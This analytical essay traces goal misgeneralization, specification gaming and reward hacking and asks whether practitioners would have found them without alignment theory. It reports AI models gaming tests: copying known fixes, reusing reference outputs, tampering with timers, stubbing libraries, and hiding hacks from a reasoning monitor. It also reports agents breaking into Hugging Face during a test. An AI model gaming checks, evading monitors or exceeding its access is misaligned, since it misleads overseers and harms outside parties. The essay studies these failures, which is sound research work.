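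Shah and colleagues' definition relies on a similar test. For CoinRun, the 2 per cent result shows that the same kind of network can learn to seek the coin with only a small change to its training. This evidence is indirect because those agents encountered moved coins during training, whereas the definition concerns how quickly an agent that had already learned to run right could change its behaviour.

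Other critics accept the phenomenon but reject the word "misgeneralization" because it implies that the training data contain a natural, correct lesson that the system has missed. For example, an agent that has seen only yellow lines has no reason to think that shape matters more than colour. Langosco and colleagues wrote that the agent's going to the yellow gem was a failure if the designers had meant it to seek lines.

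Hubinger's maze is a clearer example of the same point. He wanted the agent to find the exit and considered the green arrow a misleading proxy. In the later version with cheese, the object was the goal and its usual location was the proxy. An agent that always followed the object would therefore fail Hubinger's test but pass the later one. Defenders of the word "misgeneralization" reply that a programmer can reasonably say her software did the wrong thing when it didn't do what she intended.

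Some alignment researchers object more fundamentally that the term covers two different problems. A system might have a concept of human happiness that matches ours in familiar cases but not in extreme ones. Or it might have no such concept, only other drives whose combined effect during training resembled a concern for happiness. Early humans, they argue, were in the second situation, because they had no concept of genetic fitness to misunderstand. Correcting a skewed concept would solve the first problem, but it would not help a system whose drives have nothing to do with the concept. Both research teams defined the term by behaviour and chose to leave out the system's inner workings, so their definitions cannot distinguish the two cases.

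A failure cannot always be classified from the model's behavior alone. Shah and colleagues did not classify the InstructGPT case because doing so requires knowing whether the human raters would have preferred a refusal to the advice on stealing.

Real raters disagree with one another. If 55 out of 100 would have preferred a refusal, the case would count as goal misgeneralization. If six of those 55 changed their minds, it would become specification gaming, even if the model's answer stayed the same. The categories work well for experiments in which researchers control the reward. For a commercial system trained on thousands of conflicting judgements, they are better used to ask whether to fix the instructions to raters or the range of questions.

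### Possible remedies

More varied training is the only remedy these experiments tested directly. It worked in CoinRun, in the maze once the region was large, and in the game with monsters, but in each case the researchers already knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues warned that engineers often fail to include the relevant variety even for image classifiers, and that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing.

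They illustrated this with an imaginary assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant could learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. When the pandemic comes, she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her out of it. Varied training data could have prevented this only if an engineer in 2018 had thought to include a pandemic.

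Langosco and colleagues suggested that methods such as invariant risk minimization might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that such methods hardly improved on ordinary training for image classifiers, so without new evidence there is little reason to expect them to help much here.

Shah and colleagues also proposed keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person to decide whenever the models disagree. This would help only if the models learned different goals, but in CoinRun the wrong goal appeared consistently across random seeds. An engineer would need a way to make the models learn different goals, which is close to knowing the alternative goals in advance.

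Better knowledge of inductive bias might let researchers predict which goal a network will learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that their account establishes only that both goals are possible. They also discussed having models help evaluate other models, for instance in debates where each model is rewarded for exposing flaws in the other's actions. They thought this most promising where a system has information showing that its behaviour is not what people want, but there is no sign that the CoinRun agent has such information.

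Another proposal is to inspect a network's internal computation and select models that behave well for the right reasons. The published CoinRun agent illustrates how hard this can be. Researchers had used tools to trace what its estimates depended on, and in ordinary levels it seemed to attach value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco then moved the coin, and the agent ran past it.

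## Reward hacking in coding models, found by two communities at once

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which failed although its reward was correct, language models that write software have mostly failed by exploiting automatic tests that a program can pass without doing its job. Practitioners and safety researchers found this at about the same time. In February 2025, Jack Clark reported on both cheating reasoning models and a start-up's partly bogus speed records in one issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025). He had co-written OpenAI's post on the boat race eight years earlier.

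### Training against tests

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave a language model questions with checkable answers and had the model write 16 answers to each. A program compared the final answers to maths problems with the known ones, and ran the model's code for programming problems against prepared tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for using the required format, and nobody showed it how to reason.

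The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With this method, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

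Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and every answer has the right format. If four of the 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73. If only one passes, its advantage is 3.87. The advantage doesn't depend on how an answer passed. So if a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly and one answer passes by a trick, that answer is reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easier problem.

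Coding problems are easier to game than arithmetic problems, because tests try only some of the inputs a program might receive. SWE-bench is a widely used set of coding problems checked by tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the Verified version as 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix. In one SWE-bench task, a program had to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The tests didn't cover the case where only the first input was missing data, so a model's patch passed even though it produced an error in that case.

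Tests also fail to measure much of what programmers care about. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had software maintainers review five models' patches that had passed the automatic grader, along with the original human patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared software.) A patch that maintainers would reject isn't necessarily a hack, since a genuine but clumsy fix can also pass the tests. But training rewards hacks and clumsy fixes in the same way when they pass, just as GenProg's tests had rewarded an empty list.

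### Why DeepSeek avoided learned judges

DeepSeek decided against training a neural network to score its model's reasoning because it had observed that such reward models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also dropped models that score each step of an argument. It was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was right, and DeepSeek thought that using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

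DeepSeek still needed learned reward models for requests without a checkable answer, such as those that called for helpful or harmless replies. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves show the same trade-off, in which optimising for the proxy reward helps at first and does harm later.

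DeepSeek noticed the problem because it interfered with training a better model, and responded by changing the source of the reward and limiting the model's exposure to the risky source. This is a sensible precaution for maths problems, where it is hard to reach the right final answer by fooling the checker. For software, it replaces a learned proxy with another proxy, written tests, which can also have loopholes.

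### The kernels that did nothing

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, found such loopholes in February 2025 while trying to make faster kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework for its chips. The system kept the fast kernels that passed a correctness check and showed them to the models as examples for the next batch. This is an evolutionary algorithm with speed as its fitness function and a language model in place of random mutation.

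Sakana's team used 250 tasks from *KernelBench*, a benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The benchmark checks a new kernel by running it on random inputs and comparing its outputs with those of a trusted version. The team reported kernels at least as fast as the standard ones for 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and 50 times or more on a few.

Some of the fastest kernels had computed nothing. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay by a safety researcher, the checking program ran the trusted kernel first and left its answer in memory. The new kernel then reused that memory without computing anything, so its output matched the trusted answer exactly.

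Sakana had not noticed this before it published. A Twitter user called main_horse tested the kernels and identified the exploit, and other outsiders could not reproduce the claimed speeds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's apology, in which Sakana said it had found further exploits and closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper. Sakana had caught a different form of cheating itself before outsiders found this one. Halfacree had already reported that the company threw out some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier run.

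METR had used the same benchmark shortly before and had removed trivial or abnormal tasks. Lange and colleagues knew this but kept all 250 tasks to make comparison simple, and instead checked their best kernels for signs of exploitation.

In September, Sakana published a more thorough fix. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 when they left out tasks with loopholes. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and just three kernels with a fake speed-up of 100 times would be enough to add about 1.5 to the average of 200 tasks. The figures come from newer language models and a different run, so we cannot use them to work out how much of the February result was false.

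The team built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways, but the old kernels remained in circulation. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's public archive on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest archived kernel that was marked correct and passed a review for gaming.

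### Bug fixes from the future

SWE-bench had a simpler leak. Programmers use a tool called Git to store the history of a project's past versions. The benchmark gave an agent a project as it stood before a bug was fixed, but the stored history also contained later changes, including the fix. In 2025 a report from Meta showed that some agents were searching this history and copying the fix.

Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had written code to remove the later history and believed it was enough. They had read many records of agents at work without seeing the trick, which seemed to appear only in recent models. One member suggested that those models might have learned it through reward hacking during training. The team removed the later changes from new copies of the test environment. They thought the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, though critics pointed out that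 this estimate rested on a quick preliminary search.

Both communities call this reward hacking, although a benchmark gives no reward. The stored history was only the newest kind of leak. In 2024, researchers who examined an earlier agent's successful patches found that the bug report or its comments had supplied the solution for 32.67 per cent of them.

SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, had the same flaw. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Datacurve. Most models did not use the stored history, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in more than 12 per cent of the runs reviewed.

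The most detailed figures come from Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool and its own coding model. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57 per cent of the runs and took it from the stored history in 9 per cent. Jain then hid the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again.

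| Model | Ordinary SWE-bench Pro score | Score under stricter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If it copied fixes as often as Datacurve found, it could apparently have solved most of those bugs without copying.

The figures for Opus 4.8 support the same conclusion. According to the auditor, 63 per cent of its successful runs had retrieved the fix, and these runs accounted for about 55 points of its 87.1 score. When the fixes were out of reach, the score fell by only 14 points. This suggests that the agent could have solved roughly three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it looked up without them, assuming that the restrictions did not lower the score in other ways and that the auditor judged the runs correctly.

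Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes a benchmark it built from private code, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap in the study. Jain noted that agents tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping, so the rates depend on the instructions.

When developers blocked one way of finding a solution, models sometimes found another. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how, after the company, which develops coding models, cleaned up the local history, its agent began searching for the project and its solution on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Such a search can be cheating in a test even though it can be good practice at work, where a programmer who finds that a bug has already been fixed would be right to use the fix.

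### What safety researchers found

METR tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release and found that it tried to hack the score in between 1 and 2 per cent of attempts across two sets of tasks. In a fuller report in 2025, METR gave a rate of 30.4 per cent for o3 on one of those sets, RE-Bench, which consists of AI research problems. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task.

In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, much as Sakana's system did. The scoring program ran a reference solution first and then timed the model's. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that copied the reference solution's output, and it called this a "cheating route" in a comment. It then tampered with the timer so that it could record any speed. The trick closely resembles Sakana's, but the comment suggests that o3 had some representation of the difference between solving the task and appearing to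 solve it. GenProg's evolved programs provided no comparable evidence.

In another task, METR asked models to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does. After several failures, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a version that copied an existing model and added a little random noise to imitate the effects of training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an outside engineer's attempt to replicate the findings on this task, which he considered the easiest to hack.

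OpenAI's researchers found similar behaviour during training. They gave a model incomplete software projects and rewarded it for making all the tests pass. When a standard data library caused an error, the model replaced it with a dummy version, then did the same with 19 other files until the tests passed. The researchers used a second model to monitor the first one's written reasoning, which exposed many of the hacks. When they trained the first model against this monitor, its reasoning stopped mentioning the hacks, but it hacked only slightly less.

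*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues from such cases that earlier agents stumbled on loopholes by chance, while recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them. The essay suggests reinforcement learning as a cause, because nearly all its examples came from models trained heavily with it. But those models were also among the most capable available, and weaker ones could not have carried out many of the hacks, so the examples don't show whether reinforcement learning or greater capability explains the change.

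By June 2026, reward hacking had become a serious obstacle to METR's measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

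### Does learned hacking spread?

Safety researchers also wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave in other ways. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had trained models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that humans should be enslaved. This became known as emergent misalignment. But those models had learned by copying examples, and nobody knew whether reward hacking picked up during reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

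Anthropic tested this in a study published in November 2025. Its researchers first trained a model on artificial documents that described ways to hack tests, because Anthropic's Claude models reportedly seldom found the hacks without help. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from the company's real training that were vulnerable to these hacks. They counted hacking as established once it succeeded in more than 2 per cent of attempts.

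Six evaluations then tested the model for other misbehaviour, including sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious people, disrupting the monitoring of AI systems and pretending to share its developers' aims. As the model learned to hack, misbehaviour rose on all six.

The researchers also found three remedies: preventing the hacking, adding safety training on more varied tasks, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The success of the last remedy suggests that hacking leads to other misbehavior because the model associates it with wrongdoing. If the hack is permitted, learning it is less likely to make the model misbehave in other ways.

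Other teams have had trouble reproducing this result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried with openly available models. In 2026 two fellows of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, left out the artificial documents and let the models discover the hacks themselves.

| | Anthropic | AISI | MATS fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One of its own | Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS, in two sizes each | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b |
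| Tasks | Coding tasks from real training | Programming-contest problems with three possible hacks | Varied coding tasks with many possible hacks |
| Help in finding the hacks | Documents or a prompt | Documents or a prompt | None |
| Learned to hack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other misbehaviour | Rose on all six evaluations | Inconsistent, with an average score of 4 to 12 per cent in the best cases | About zero |

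The MATS fellows' models learned to reward hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models hacked more often on new tasks, especially coding tasks like those in training. In unfamiliar settings they often tried one exploit and gave up. The fellows concluded that the models had learned specific tricks and a mild tendency to use them, without becoming generally malicious.

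They also tested the idea behind inoculation prompting by reversing it. During training, they told a model that hacking was evil and that it must never do it, but still rewarded it for hacking. If misbehaviour spreads because the model is disobeying a moral rule, this should have made it spread more. The model briefly hacked less and then resumed, and its scores for other misbehaviour hardly changed.

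Both models became misaligned when the fellows trained them on written examples of bad behaviour, so they were not immune. The artificial documents might explain the difference, by teaching a model to treat reward hacking as a single kind of bad conduct. But Anthropic and AISI both saw hacking lead to some wider misbehaviour when they used a prompt instead of the documents. The fellows thought their training might have been too weak or too narrow, and they did not claim that hacking can never have this effect.

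Published results may exaggerate how often learned hacking spreads to other misbehaviour. In the discussion of the MATS report, one researcher said that several teams had privately tried and failed to produce the effect through reinforcement learning, and had published nothing. This is hearsay, but it fits the usual pattern in which surprising results are published more easily than failures. Researchers at OpenAI reported finding no such misbehaviour in one of their models on two of Anthropic's evaluations, though that model had rarely hacked successfully during training and so had little hacking behaviour to spread. On present evidence, the effect can occur, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

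### Hacking that left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, described the break-in as an attempt to get the test's solutions. METR investigated the agents' records and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, the agents were trying to score well and harmed an organisation that had no part in the test.

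In response to the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three less serious incidents, involving six runs. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that its surroundings were simulated and had no internet connection, which was wrong because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner. These incidents are weaker evidence of reward hacking than the OpenAI case, because a model that relied on what it was told had reason to think nothing it touched was real.

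### What each community asked next

Practitioners mostly asked whether a score was genuine and how to close the loophole. Sakana built a stricter benchmark, DeepSeek chose a reward that was harder to fool, and the SWE-bench team removed the future fixes. Their work was not wholly independent, since they used the term "reward hacking", which alignment researchers had helped popularize. But an engineer who wants a fast kernel has a practical reason to reject one that does nothing, even without knowing any alignment theory.

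Safety researchers asked what a hack revealed about the model. The 2025 essay lists questions such as whether hacking learned on some tasks carries over to others, whether a model trained not to commit obvious hacks will commit subtle ones instead, and how often models hack tasks they could have solved honestly. Cursor's figures help answer the last question, although Jain collected them to find out which benchmark scores could be trusted.

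The two sets of questions overlap elsewhere too. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is a measurement problem, much like Cursor's. Jain ended with a worry familiar from alignment theory, that models which recognise a test may change their behaviour in ways no sealed environment can prevent. NIST, the US standards institute, also treats cheating on evaluations and reward hacking in training as related problems.

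Closing a loophole may not answer the safety researchers' question. According to Vaughan (2026) in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5.2 had learned during training to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added a filter that combined fixed rules with a language model as judge, and kept training the model to suppress the behaviour. Vaughan writes that GLM-5.2 still showed this behaviour on the unmodified version of SWE-bench Pro.

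## Would the experiments have been done anyway?

Practitioners and safety researchers caught coding models gaming their tests at about the same time, but in most of the other cases one community found the failure years before the other. The table gives the order of events in all seven cases.

| Case | First sighting | First general description | First deliberate experiment | Did alignment theory prompt it? |
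|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues in image and language models | 1960s, a suspicion about tank photographs | By 2011, as bias in image collections | 2016, wolves photographed only in snow | No |
| Equal test scores, different behaviour | Before 2020, in scattered reports | 2020 | 2020, fifty copies of one network | No sign of it |
| Driving policies that copy the wrong cause | 2006, off-road driving | 2018–19, as causal confusion | 2019 | No |
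| Reward and fitness bugs | About 1983, Eurisko | 1999, for shaping rewards and for fitness functions | None known | No |
| Specification gaming as a research topic | As in the row above | 2016, as reward hacking | 2017, small test environments | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | 2021, a published CoinRun agent | 2019 | 2021, the moved coin | Yes |
| Reward hacking in coding models | By early 2025 | Already available from 2016 | 2025, a model trained on hackable tasks | Partly |

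Some of these dates are uncertain. Evolution researchers never published most of their stories, so earlier cases probably exist. Ring and Orseau's 2011 "delusion box" might also count as the first deliberate case of reward hacking, since Amodei and colleagues cite it as a demonstration in a model environment. Counting it would not change the last column, because Ring and Orseau were also reasoning about very capable agents.

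Practitioners ran deliberate experiments on wrong cues, underspecification and causal confusion without prompting from alignment theory. They had seen reward bugs for decades but had run no such experiment on them. Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking in coding models are the only failures that researchers described in general terms before anyone saw them, and the description of reward hacking was based on earlier systems. Whether practitioners would eventually have run the experiments on specification gaming and goal misgeneralization depends partly on how often different people make the same discovery independently.

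### How often a discovery has a second finder

Historians have long lists of discoveries made more than once. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. He had put the idea more strongly in 1961, writing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). His examples included Henry Cavendish, who died leaving many discoveries that nobody knew about and that others later made again. An example from computer science is Cook's theorem, a basic result about which problems are hard for computers, which Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, includes among the discoveries made twice at nearly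 the same time.

Merton also cautioned that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many people tried. If few people work on a problem, he wrote, its solution may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

A list of repeated discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. For protein structures, which biologists deposit in a shared database before publication, the figure was 2.9 per cent. US patent disputes suggest a much lower rate, about 0.02 per cent.

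Clancy then asked what happens when a researcher drops an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years lies between

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a project takes two years, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and the range rises to 74–82 per cent. These figures assume that the yearly chance is constant and the same for every idea. Clancy doubted the second assumption because researchers crowd into problems that look important. One group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being published each year, the probability that it stays unpublished for 20 years falls to 12 per cent. By this reasoning, the ideas most easily lost are those that turn out to be important but did not look it beforehand.

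Wars have occasionally tested this by separating researchers. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics became less similar. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, although Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. No such barrier has separated alignment researchers from practitioners since 2016. The closest comparison is with practitioners before Bostrom's book, who saw many reward bugs and attached little importance to them, though their agents were also much weaker.

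Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citations to argue that breakthroughs are inevitable. They looked for papers that displaced their own most-cited reference, which means that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. Their measure is

D = (N_i − N_j)/(N_i + N_j + N_k)

where N_i counts later papers that cite the new work but not its references, N_j those that cite both, and N_k those that cite only the references. If the counts were 70, 10 and 20, D would be 0.6. Li and colleagues took 12,564 influential papers with a D above 0.2 and treated those that displaced the same reference as versions of one discovery. By this method, Watson and Crick and also Franklin and Gosling displaced a mistaken triple-helix model of DNA in 1953.

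Merton's model treated repeated discovery as a matter of chance, with the number of finders per discovery following a Poisson distribution. If each possible discovery had one finder on average, 37 per cent would have none, 37 per cent one, 18 per cent two and 8 per cent more. Li and colleagues found that a few discoveries had far more finders than chance would produce, which agrees with Clancy's point about crowded problems.

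Their evidence for inevitability is weaker. Citation data cannot include a breakthrough that nobody made, and two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues also describe multiple discoveries as "not independent", so without one discoverer, others might not have made the discovery either. They also excluded conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work, including Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment.

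Philosophers have also questioned whether repeated discovery shows that a result was inevitable. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) compares the dispute to the disagreement between the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris about whether evolution would produce similar results if it ran again. Researchers who independently reach the same result have usually learned the same theories and use the same tools. Their agreement may show only what follows from that shared background, which could itself have been different.

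In 2025, different people caught Sakana's system and OpenAI's o3 exploiting kernel speed tests by copying the reference answer. But the two tests worked in much the same way, and the people who reported the exploits already knew the term "reward hacking". The two discoveries are therefore weak evidence of what practitioners would have found without that background.

### Never, later, or under another name

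Without alignment theory, an experiment might have happened at the same time under another name, years later, or never. Even Li and colleagues, who consider breakthroughs inevitable, think funding and collaboration affect how and when they occur.

Researchers often rediscover ideas under another name. *Re-inventing Willis* lists mathematical models that researchers in different fields found repeatedly. In one of them, which Herbert Simon published in 1955, whatever is already common grows fastest. Other researchers rediscovered this model in 1992 and 1999.

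A different name matters only if the content is different too. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* similarly argues that a science of planets that differed from ours only in vocabulary would not be an interesting alternative. By that standard, Song and colleagues' "observational overfitting" differs from goal misgeneralization in more than name, because they measured only lost reward and did not separate wrong goals from lost skill.

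Hindsight makes discoveries look more inevitable than they were. Virmajoki (2020), in *Forever Trusting Who We Are. Can We Escape the Present Science?*, discusses Tambolo's argument that people struggle to imagine a plausible alternative to the science they have, and so may judge existing science inevitable. Similarly, moving the coin looks like an obvious test now that somebody has done it.

### People who belonged to both communities

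John Schulman's career makes it hard to say what machine learning would have looked like without alignment theory. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and in 2017 he and his colleagues introduced PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents. In 2019 he co-wrote Procgen, the benchmark that supplied the CoinRun levels, with Jacob Hilton and two others. He and Hilton were also co-authors of the 2022 study of over-optimised reward models.

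A researcher could want a tool like Procgen without any interest in misaligned goals. Langosco and colleagues describe it as a tool for studying how efficiently agents learn and how well they handle new levels of the same kind. Schulman, who helped create Procgen, had already written about agents that fail when conditions change, so someone who thinks the theory was essential could argue that Procgen owed something to it. But his career also supports the opposite view, because a researcher who designed learning algorithms and tests of generalization was well placed to find these failures without reading Bostrom.

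Other researchers also linked alignment research to mainstream machine learning. D. Sculley co-wrote an article on technical debt that Amodei and colleagues cited in 2016, and he was the last author of the underspecification paper in 2020. David Krueger had published on invariant prediction, the subject of invariant risk minimization, before he joined the CoinRun team. Orseau described the delusion box in 2011 and, for the 2022 paper, ran the calculation that separated agents from devices.

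A fair thought experiment therefore supposes that nobody had written about AI systems that pursue unintended goals, but that these people still worked in machine learning. Their careers would probably have gone differently, which makes it harder to estimate how likely the experiments would have been, but doesn't clearly make them more or less likely.

### Specification gaming

Practitioners would have run these experiments anyway only if they kept running into the failure and it caused them more and more trouble, if someone recognized the separate cases as the same problem, and if someone had a reason to cause the failure deliberately.

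Reward hacking clearly causes problems for developers. DeepSeek restricted its use of learned reward models because reward hacking interfered with training, and Sakana had to apologise for false speed records. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had noticed that reward hacking could already force engineers to do substantial extra work and that it often went undetected inside larger systems.

The best objection is that alignment researchers helped create the conditions for the failure. Learned reward models are easy to exploit, and Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict the reward from a few examples. Their discussion drew heavily on an informal essay by one of them. Without alignment theory, companies might have adopted learned rewards later and seen the failures later. But the same discussion cites earlier work that used human feedback directly as the reward, so the idea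 was not theirs alone. Coding models can also exploit ordinary software tests, as GenProg's evolved programs had done years before.

It is less clear that someone would have connected the instances. Practitioners had general ideas to build on, but these mostly stayed in their own fields. Goodhart published his law in 1975. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell explained which shaping rewards are safe, and Schoenauer and his co-authors described evolution as a debugger for fitness functions. Merton observed that scientists often publish a finding that nobody notices until someone else rediscovers it, and the 1999 paper on fitness functions may be an example.

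The 33-year gap between Eurisko and the 2016 paper suggests that practitioners did not consider reward bugs an important general problem. If the chance of somebody turning them into a general research topic had been 10 per cent a year, a wait that long would have been only 3 per cent likely. At 2.5 per cent a year, close to Clancy's figure for ordinary projects, it would have been 43 per cent likely. But the yearly chance was probably rising. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously, which would explain why researchers had studied the problem so little.

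Practitioners also needed a reason to provoke the failure on purpose, and they had one when a loophole could do enough damage to justify testing for it. Sakana built a stricter benchmark after its embarrassment, and Robert Feldt had proposed much earlier using evolution to find faults in software. A company that tunes language models can use an over-optimisation curve to decide when to stop. But an engineer can usually repair a faulty reward with less work than an experiment would take, and the three teams that studied reward hacking systematically in 2022 all had ties to alignment research.

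Practitioners would very probably (around 90 per cent) have run deliberate experiments on specification gaming by 2026, though later than alignment researchers did. Sakana's benchmark came eight years after the test environments of 2017 and three years after the studies of 2022, which suggests a delay of roughly three to eight years. Practitioners might have called the subject over-optimisation or benchmark gaming. They are less likely, at perhaps 60 per cent, to have proved that almost no proxy is safe, because engineers can repair a particular reward without such a proof.

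Company archives could change these estimates. The likely delay would be shorter if records showed that advertising engineers had deliberately made their systems exploit a faulty measure before 2014, and longer if notes from Sakana or DeepSeek showed that engineers looked for loopholes because they had read alignment papers. A large body of experiments on exploited proxies would be good evidence of an independent line of work if the papers credited their ideas to economics or the 1999 theorem rather than to alignment research.

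### Goal misgeneralization

To discover goal misgeneralization, researchers had to train agents that had the fault, give them a test that exposed it, and notice that the agents were still competent.

Such agents existed. The researchers who moved the coin found the fault in a CoinRun agent that others had published. *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a companion post to the paper by Shah and colleagues, says that the two examples from the wild involved "no coaxing at all". However, one of these might be specification gaming, and the other appeared only when researchers created a misleading partner.

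A commenter on the post suggested that competent failures of this kind occur only in odd circumstances. The reply was that this was true of the systems of the time but would not be true of future ones, which would be more general and more competent. If that is right, practitioners would have met the failure more often as systems improved, so the experiments would more likely have been done later than not at all.

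The test took little work, because it only required moving a coin. Many people in reinforcement learning were already studying how agents generalise, and in 2020 two widely noticed papers, on shortcuts and on underspecification, had recommended testing models under changed conditions. But people who used Procgen in the normal way would not have moved the coin, because its training and test levels come from the same distribution. Song and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun in 2019 and did not report such a test. Nobody is known to have published one in the next two years either, but that is weak evidence, because even if there were a 10 per cent chance each year of somebody doing it, there would be an 81 per cent chance of two years passing without it.

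Practitioners were least likely to take the last step of seeing the agent as competently pursuing a wrong goal. Geirhos and colleagues came close in 2020 by describing networks that generalize in an unintended direction. But according to Langosco and colleagues, no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, and research on generalization had largely failed to distinguish agents that pursue a wrong goal from agents that lose their skill.

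*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is stronger evidence that this distinction was easy to miss. It was written by researchers who knew both fields and set out to sort accidents by their causes. When the objective was correct, it attributes accidents to poor or insufficient training data or to a model that was not expressive enough. It does not include an agent that is given a correct reward but learns a different goal. If these researchers could miss this category in 2016, a practitioner who saw an agent run past a coin might well have reported only a drop in score.

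As a starting point, Clancy's yearly rates of 2.5 and 10 per cent give cumulative chances of 16 and 52 per cent over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because the test required unusually few resources and many researchers were working on closely related questions. A reasonable estimate is a two-in-three chance that a practitioner would by now have published a test in which a trained agent skilfully ran past a moved goal. The chance that somebody would also have counted wrong goals separately from lost skill is lower, perhaps one in three. Both figures are much less certain than the one for specification gaming and could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

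The moved-coin experiment therefore resembles the ideas that Clancy considered most fragile. Anyone could have done it, but without the theory it would have looked like a minor check on a video game.

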